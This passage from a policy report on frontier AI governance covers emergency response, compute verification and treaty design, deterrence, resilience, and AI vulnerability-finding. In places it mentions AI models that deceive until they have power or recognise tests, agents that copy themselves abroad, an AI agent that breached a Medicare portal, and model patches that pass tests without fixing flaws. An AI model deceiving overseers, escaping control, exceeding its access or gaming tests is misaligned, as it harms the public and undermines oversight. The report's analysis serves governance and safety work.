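*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from advanced AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. The assessment used 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August. Most countries did fairly well on setting up institutions, but worse on technical testing, checking compliance and holding people accountable. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% also had a reasonably stable capacity to control how organisations deploy AI.

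The assessment also found marked gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and joint exercises between countries. Some governments may have secret plans that the assessors couldn't count, but secrecy would prevent hospitals, cloud companies and foreign governments from rehearsing them.

American law doesn't yet settle who would be in charge in an emergency. The two emergency bills give the power to different departments. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) says, though, that Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A dispute over authority could take up most of an emergency that lasts only hours.

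The Fable suspension was the closest thing to a full-scale drill, but it was easy because the company cooperated, the model didn't resist, and customers could switch to other models. A real emergency might involve an agent running on stolen computing power, or a model that hospitals and banks couldn't stop using at short notice. Officials would need to know in advance which services could fail, who could keep them running by other means, and whom to call at each cloud company. If the agent had copied itself to servers abroad, they would also need another government to act on their warning within hours.

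## International agreements and how compliance could be checked

If one country halts a dangerous model, a company elsewhere can build a similar one, and the harm can still reach the country that acted. A government that slows its own developers may also lose the lead to a less careful rival. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) concludes that individual countries struggle to contain the risks of AI but can't escape them. An agreement wouldn't need to include every country at the start, though. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models, so a deal between those two governments could cover most of the danger for some years.

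The parties would have to limit something they can count. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing power behind AI, is much easier to find than algorithms, which fit on a memory stick, or ideas, which researchers carry in their heads. Few companies can make the chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory. The goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

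The chips also need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip launched in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, as much as roughly 8,000 American homes.

### From declaration to inspection

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply. It would start with each government declaring every site above an agreed size, the chips there and their owners.

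The other side would then compare the list with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China. Chinese officials may know where those chips are, but American officials couldn't tell whether a declaration included all of them. An amnesty would probably help, since owners who expect punishment have reason not to declare their chips.

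New chips are easier to track than old ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a licensed site. If they lost control of the process, the parties could stop production at the few factories that make the chips.

Inspectors would count the chips at the declared sites, check serial numbers and install tamper-proof cameras. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, because a government that cheats won't declare the site where it is breaking the agreement.

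Inspectors who count chips still can't tell whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. One solution is to record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that stores a time-stamped fingerprint, called a hash, of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Altered data would produce a different hash, and the hash doesn't reveal the data itself. Inspectors can later choose some of the traffic and ask the operator to show that a declared task produced it.

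Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample of the work. If the operator has faked 5,000 tasks and inspectors check one task in 1,000 at random, the chance that they miss every fake is 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 0.7%. Deciding whose computers should repeat the work is harder. Inspectors who use their own might learn trade secrets or read customers' messages, but if they use the operator's, they have to trust equipment controlled by the party they suspect of cheating.

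A cruder method is to limit how fast racks of chips can send data to each other. Racks that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, while a rack that runs a model for customers sends out mostly text. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending an update for a model with a trillion parameters would take 28 hours, at one byte per parameter. But compressing the update a hundredfold would cut this to 17 minutes, and researchers have already trained smaller models with that much compression.

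The last step is to look for undeclared sites. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other steps do. They can't rule out that a government actively concealing its sites could hide some with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

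### What a hidden 1% could do

In *Plan A*, the course the AI Futures Project recommends in its AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the verification scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, inspectors find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers know their customers, while the rest stay hidden. The two countries move the chips that were found to licensed sites that both can audit.

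A share of 1.5% is much smaller than the 5% Koopmanschap and Barten arrive at. It may be achievable because governments would have better information than outside researchers, including company records and intelligence. They would still need to know more about China's smuggled chips than anyone has published.

Even 1% of today's 20.2 million chips, or about 200,000, would give a secret project a lot of computing power. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and averages half that speed, together they would take less than 12 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which California's safety law starts to apply. The project could train about 30 models at that level a year.

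Keeping up with the best developers would be much harder, because researchers use a great deal of compute on experiments. In the online discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI 2040 team estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Better algorithms could make up for the shortfall. The project would close a 30-fold gap in about three years if it tripled the efficiency of its algorithms every year, or in about ten years if it improved their efficiency by 40% a year.

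Alexander reports that the owner of the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is plausible only if secret researchers improve their algorithms much more slowly than the industry does today. They probably would, because they would have so little compute for experiments, unless they could copy published discoveries. The AI 2040 team estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project reaches AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The team considers it far more likely that the deal breaks down.

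A party violating the agreement would also have to house its chips. A single site with 200,000 chips would draw 200 megawatts. If the chips were spread over 20 sites of 10 megawatts, each with a 20% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that all of them would escape notice that year would be only about 1%. With 200 sites of 1 megawatt, each with a 1% chance of discovery, it would be 13%. These figures assume that discoveries are independent, but one informer at headquarters could expose every site at once.

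Splitting up the chips also makes training harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

The scheme offers little protection against misuse. A few dozen chips can run a large stolen or downloaded model, so a group seeking help with a bioweapon would need far less than 1%.

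### What engineers have built

Satellites, electricity records and informers are available now, and inspectors could count chips with existing tools. Devices that confirm what the chips are doing are less developed. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which records network traffic and repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo has also tried wiping a rack's memory so that no secret work survives, but an early test took about a day, which is too long to repeat often in a working data centre. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including failures.

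Nobody has yet shown that these methods work across a large data centre whose owner wants to cheat. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre and more places to test equipment. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that rules for data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

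Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. The chip would use a secret key to answer, and since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would show that the chip was less than 150 kilometres from the sender. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another place. In July 2025 the Trump administration recommended location checks in its AI Action Plan, but TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025) reported that the details remained unclear.

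### As training needs fewer chips

Any limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips today, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same model would need 10,000 chips after about two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after six. Inspectors using satellite images would then have to find sites the size of a shipping container instead of data centres the size of a small town. Faster chips and better methods of training across distant sites would shorten that time.

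The parties could lower the limit each year, but would then have to watch many more people. They could also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, though research is much harder to police than a data centre. Alexander accepts that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once university-grade computers can train dangerous AI. He therefore sees compute controls as a way to gain a decade or two to solve the underlying problem.

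Some critics think the controls would be oppressive from the start. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who calls Plan A well-intentioned but a recipe for authoritarianism. Alexander replies that an H100 chip costs about $40,000, so the rules wouldn't affect ordinary phones and laptops. His reply is convincing as long as dangerous training requires thousands of these chips. If consumer hardware were ever enough, inspectors would need access to people's homes, and the scheme would start to resemble the total surveillance Bostrom imagined.

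### A halt to superintelligence

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely. Existing AI could stay in use, but the agreement would limit training and restrict research that makes it more efficient. Governments would move chips to monitored sites. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

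Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft's limits with those in three other proposals: a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table's last column applies the chip-speed assumptions above to an undeclared site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach the ban |
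| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's halt | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 2.3 days |
| Pause button | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No figure | 23 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 6.3 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 6.3 years |

A high limit is easier to enforce but allows more dangerous models. According to Belfield, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. MIRI's ban would start at a twentieth of that amount, while the two highest limits are 50 times that amount. If efficiency triples every year, three years of progress more than make up for a twentyfold cut in compute, which is a reason to set the limit as low as MIRI does, even though it looks extreme for a technology that people already use.

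To address the enforcement problem, MIRI also limits unmonitored sites to the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would take about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Inspectors couldn't spot such small sites from space, so they would depend almost entirely on tracing chips before anyone hid them.

The draft's writers list serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that the controls create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more of them. A halt is simpler to check than a managed slowdown because inspectors don't have to decide which advances are safe. But it would have to last for an unknown length of time while the number of chips needed to break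 it kept falling.

### An inspectorate for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check that countries regulate their developers properly. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that pass this check could import advanced chips. This would give countries a strong reason to join. Governments could start with tests and chip registers before agreeing on inspections.

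The import rule would work best on countries that can't make their own chips. China can, through companies such as Huawei and SMIC, although it still wants better foreign chips. So Belfield's scheme could keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more countries but not stop a race between the two leading ones. Belfield noted in 2024 that better algorithms or distributed training would make the scheme much less compelling.

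### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead of trust. Their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). The expectation that other states would sabotage its AI infrastructure is meant to deter any state from trying to dominate them with superintelligence. The attacks might start with hacking and escalate to missile strikes.

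Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects needs no treaty, and powerful states already have many of the necessary weapons. But the timing is much harder than in nuclear deterrence, because a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage a superintelligence project before it is finished. It is also not obvious when ordinary AI development becomes an attempt at domination, so a state could attack too late or start a war over a normal product.

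AI 2040 combines inspections with a threat of retaliation, since each side can destroy the other's compute if it cheats. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that even a few days' delay in detecting a breach or responding to it could be too long. By then, AI might have finished improving itself, or the cheating side might have copied its models and best ideas to another site, giving it a head start in rebuilding.

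Faster responses leave less time to discover a mistake. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts between 335 and 1,325. If each had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm each year, there would be about 3 to 13 false alarms a year. That would be tolerable if each led to a visit from inspectors, but not if each led to an air strike. Sabotage is therefore more useful as a last resort to back up an inspection system than as a substitute for one.

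### Lessons from weapons treaties

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international body to control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. Hatz reviews research that attributes the failure to Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and tested its own bomb in 1949.

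China could be reluctant to freeze AI at today's level because it would be stopping while behind the United States. Mowshowitz reports a common objection to AI 2040 that China won't accept staying behind and the United States will insist on staying ahead. He agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but points out that other deals looked impossible until both sides had enough to gain. AI 2040 tries to solve the problem by giving both countries the same rising limit and making research public.

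The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the others gave up the right to build them, accepted inspections and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. According to research that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. The United States and China do not yet share a comparable understanding of what would make AI stable.

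The failures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are also relevant to an AI agreement. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the programme's size only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors the right to search undeclared sites from the start, and it would need a plan for responding to a member that withdraws and keeps its AI chips.

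Nuclear inspectors also must accept small gaps in their accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% error would leave enough for ten bombs unaccounted for. Missing chips are less immediately dangerous, because their owner would still need years of research to build a superintelligence. But the amount of computing needed to build one shrinks threefold every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb.

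The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to detect cheating and might expose commercial and military secrets.

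American officials could raise both objections to inspecting AI. Large data centres are still more like uranium plants than laboratories, so inspectors can find them. If dangerous training came to need only a few hundred chips, AI would be closer to biology, where a weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine laboratory.

Even good treaties end. Alexander notes that the START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States withdrew. If an AI agreement collapsed after ten years, both sides might have far more chips than at the start and be able to race much faster than before.

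### Where diplomacy stands

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan) and nine companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

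The companies promised to have a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. If kept, that promise would cover some of the in-house systems that European law misses. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them argue about when it is appropriate. Governments and companies will work towards common tests and alerts about serious incidents, but for a joint reporting system they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no limit on capability or compute, gives no dates and appoints no inspectors.

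Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring in the United States and China, which are both members, though the G20 can't bind either of them.

China has mostly argued for a process centred on the United Nations and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report, written mainly by Chinese institutions, supports a UN-centred framework and criticises export controls as zero-sum. The United States has used those controls to slow China down. This makes verification harder to negotiate, because a device that reports a chip's location could be used to enforce a fair agreement or to help the United States keep chips from Chinese companies. China would probably want better access to chips in return for accepting verification.

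The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and the Security Council held a meeting on AI in September 2026. The Paris declaration lists that meeting among the efforts that helped make cooperation possible. Alexander says the monitoring devices need one to two years of work. If that is right and governments negotiate limits on AI, they would have to start paying for the devices during the negotiations, or they could sign an agreement before inspectors had the equipment to check compliance.

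## Resilience and adjusting step by step

A treaty on AI chips would bind governments for years to limits based on today's guesses about which systems will be dangerous and how much computing power those systems will need. Some researchers think such guesses are too unreliable to base a plan on. They would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb the damage from many kinds of failure, recover and correct course.

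### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity and the internet, and can stay in control of it. They count those technologies as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

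Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from people's use of them. Someone has to turn a better model into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity's effect still didn't show in productivity figures nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and this caution is reasonable. One tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the main economic effects to take decades, however fast AI methods improve.

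Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show it to be zero. They also see slow adoption as a safeguard. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. However, a model that behaved well only until it had more power would pass such early trials. They recognise this, but treat deception as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to solve. Models have since become better at recognising tests, which makes that answer less reassuring than it was in 2025.

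Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, as they launch a research non-profit, STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to need serious reform. If AI could design drugs faster than clinics could test them, for example, they would look for ways to speed up trials. They still expect the pace to depend on how fast people and organisations change. Alignment is only one of the defences they want, and they call resilience the most neglected. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that the debate offers concrete ideas for building and aligning AI but few for preparing society for it.

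In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI might speed up AI methods without limit, though they thought AI research was more likely to be automated gradually. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure progress towards self-improvement to give early warning of it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. But METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which suggests that a company can gain a lot from AI that can't yet write a good paper.

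The argument from slow adoption is also weakest here. Hospitals may need decades to reorganise, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but if a system can do serious harm from inside its developer's data centre, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. OpenAI's agent, for example, breached the Medicare portal without any Australian official having to adopt it.

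### The Collingridge dilemma

The idea that forecasts are a poor basis for technology policy is older than modern AI. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). When cars were new, for example, the British authorities worried a great deal about the dust that cars raised from unsealed roads. By the time the effects on the climate became clear, people had built whole cities around cars.

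Collingridge thought the answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct, not to predict better. Genus and Stirling list his advice, which includes keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably if a decision turns out wrong, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. An electricity company with 50 small power stations can drop a bad design more easily than one that has put all its money into two giant ones.

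For AI, this would mean starting with cheap, reversible measures, delaying expensive or irreversible commitments, and spending heavily on noticing mistakes. It would also mean building the capacity to act before knowing which action will be necessary. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides that capacity into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to win political support. A government can work on all of these without predicting when superintelligence will arrive. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* likewise urges policymakers to react nimbly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

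Adjusting step by step can still call for early action. Chip limits get harder to enforce every year as training needs fewer chips, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. Keeping options open is therefore a good reason to register chips and build inspection equipment now, even for someone who doubts they will be needed. It is also a reason to be wary of releasing very capable open models.

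Narayanan and Kapoor lean toward supporting open models because they want defenders everywhere to have good AI and don't want society to depend on a few suppliers. They sort resilience measures into four groups and admit that the fourth group could backfire.

| Type of measure | Examples | If superintelligence arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
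| Building capacity | Technical expertise in government, research on risks, transparency from developers | Still useful |
| Preparing for particular dangers | Early warning systems, incident reporting, AI tools for defenders | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and authority more widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

Advocates of resilience oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations. If safety depends on a few companies guarding their models, a single theft can undo it. A weakness in one model can also expose thousands of products that rely on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

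For the last group, they advise proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, but they don't specify what evidence should prompt the change. Adjusting step by step needs such a trigger as much as a detailed plan does, because without one, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. Governments also need to know how well prepared they are. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (2025)* offers one way to assess this, using indicators of a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, but a score can't show how large a shock the country would survive.

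### Bringing protective technology forward

Governments and funders can influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom's idea of slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones is known as differential technology development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned it into a policy principle in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They favour technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or replace it with something less harmful. For research on lethal viruses, these could be better containment equipment, a broad vaccine, or a way to do the same experiments with a harmless virus.

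Funding protective technologies first takes less foresight than a full roadmap, because a funder doesn't need to know when a danger will arrive to see that a vaccine should come before it. It still takes some foresight, because funders can be wrong about which technologies are protective. For example, research on a vaccine can also teach people how a virus evades immunity.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants faster progress on sturdy infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security and tools for judging information. He also prefers defences that work without a central authority, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them. Clean indoor air, for example, protects people without the surveillance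 that Bostrom's collars would involve.

Clean air is a good biological example. Ventilation, filters and certain ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs, so nobody has to guess which germ an attacker will choose. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would produce about 59,000 new cases. If cleaner air halved transmission, that round would produce about 58. If it cut transmission by more than two-thirds, the outbreak would die out. Cleaner air would do much less against a disease that spreads by touch or mostly between people who live together.

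Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about limiting access to dangerous materials and equipment, which hinders bioterrorists with or without help from AI. They conclude that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. But if AI makes attempts more common, the same limits will let more attacks through. A defence that stops 95% of attempts lets through, on average, one attack every 20 years if there is one attempt a year, and one attack every year if there are 20 attempts a year.

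Developers can remove a whole class of software flaws by changing the programming language. Many older programs are in languages that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it, which an attacker can use to take over the machine. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) tracks the flaws that the company's models find in open-source software, and about two-thirds of those with public records are memory errors of this general kind. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically, and the American defence research agency DARPA funds work on translating old code into Rust by machine. Translation wouldn't prevent attacks that use stolen passwords or faulty login checks, and careless translation could add new mistakes.

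Such work is hard to fund because most of the benefit goes to people other than the one paying. A landlord who installs air filters also protects everyone his tenants would have infected, but he can't charge them for it. Governments can pay for protections directly, promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or require protections in building codes, as they do with fire exits. Buterin has also promoted quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred people giving $1 each would bring it $10,000, while one person giving $100 would bring it only $100. The method directs money to things that many people value, but someone with 100 fake accounts could cheat it, and obscure defensive work attracts few donors.

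### When finding flaws outruns fixing them

Software is one of the few areas where resilience can be measured. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and keeps a public record of the results.

By November the search had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

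That comparison is too harsh. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that the 217 flaws are only some of the 629 that Anthropic's dashboard counts as patched. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

By Anthropic's own figures, it was still reporting flaws faster than maintainers were patching them. In May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard text reproduced in Openwall (2026). By November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if nobody reported another flaw.

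Many of those reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found that 19 of a batch of 34 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were still pending. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% genuine findings covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The models also overstate severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

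There aren't enough people to sort the serious flaws from the rest. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service lets projects request free scans and judge the results themselves. That gets reports out sooner but gives more work to maintainers, many of them volunteers.

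AI could also help with the repairs, though it has been less reliable at them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program worked. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. These were hard cases and newer models may do better, but for now a skilled person has to review the patches too.

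Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that people and organisations would limit what AI could achieve, and the ledger supports this. Here, though, the delay affects the defenders, who have to confirm a flaw, write a patch, test it and persuade users to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and doesn't need anyone's permission. Others can find the same flaws too, as shown by the 18 published flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger's growing number of duplicates, which VulnCheck takes as a sign of this, is weaker evidence because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as repeats of the company's own findings.

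So far the backlog seems to have done little damage. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But public records mostly cover flaws that already have a patch, so we can infer little from this count about the thousands that don't. The cheapest improvement would probably be to pay more people to check and repair open-source software, since another 10,000 reports would do little good while the last 4,000 are still waiting.

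### If nobody is left to learn

Resilience assumes that people survive a failure and learn from it, which an existential catastrophe would prevent. Adjusting step by step also assumes that small failures come before large ones. People could learn from the Medicare breach, which did fairly little harm, but a capable system that hid its aims might not cause a small failure first.

Defenders of resilience can reply that it also makes the final failure less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience to include lowering the chance that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, leads to harm. A disaster becomes existential only if it spreads and every attempt at recovery fails, and clean air, secure software and food reserves can each interrupt that sequence. A hostile AI would also need ways to act on the world, and some of these would depend on the same insecure computers that criminals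 exploit.

The value of resilience depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the total risk is 10%, of which 3 percentage points come from attacks and accidents that better-prepared people could survive, and 7 from a superintelligence that nobody can correct. If resilience halves the risk from attacks and accidents and cuts the risk from superintelligence by a tenth, the total falls to 7.8%. That is a large gain from measures that are worth taking anyway, but most of the risk remains. Someone who considers superintelligence a confused idea, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would attribute nearly all the risk to attacks and accidents and see much less need for measures other than resilience.

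Resilience would also make it easier to stop a dangerous system, since officials will hesitate less to order a shutdown if hospitals and banks can work for a month without AI. The same preparation would help against gradual disempowerment, because people can replace a system only if they still know how to manage without it.

Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered what to do if superintelligence could arrive before defences were ready. One option was to build large AI chips so that they stop working unless several international bodies approve their use every week. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two while people prepared. This mechanism would need the chip tracking and international agreement that many supporters of resilience hoped to avoid, and engineers would have to build it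 into the chips years before anyone knew whether it was necessary.

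## Complete plans compared

Many measures against AI risk depend on one another. Buterin's weekly chip approvals, for example, need an international agreement, and a company's pause achieves little if its rivals keep developing AI. Some researchers therefore want a single plan that puts the measures in order, because trying to fit them together is the easiest way to see the gaps between them.

### Writing the story in which a policy works

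The AI Futures Project recommends testing policies with "scenario scrutiny", which requires a policy's supporters to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. The group thinks most AI proposals fail this test because the writer discovers that a step doesn't work or has worse side effects than supporters admitted.

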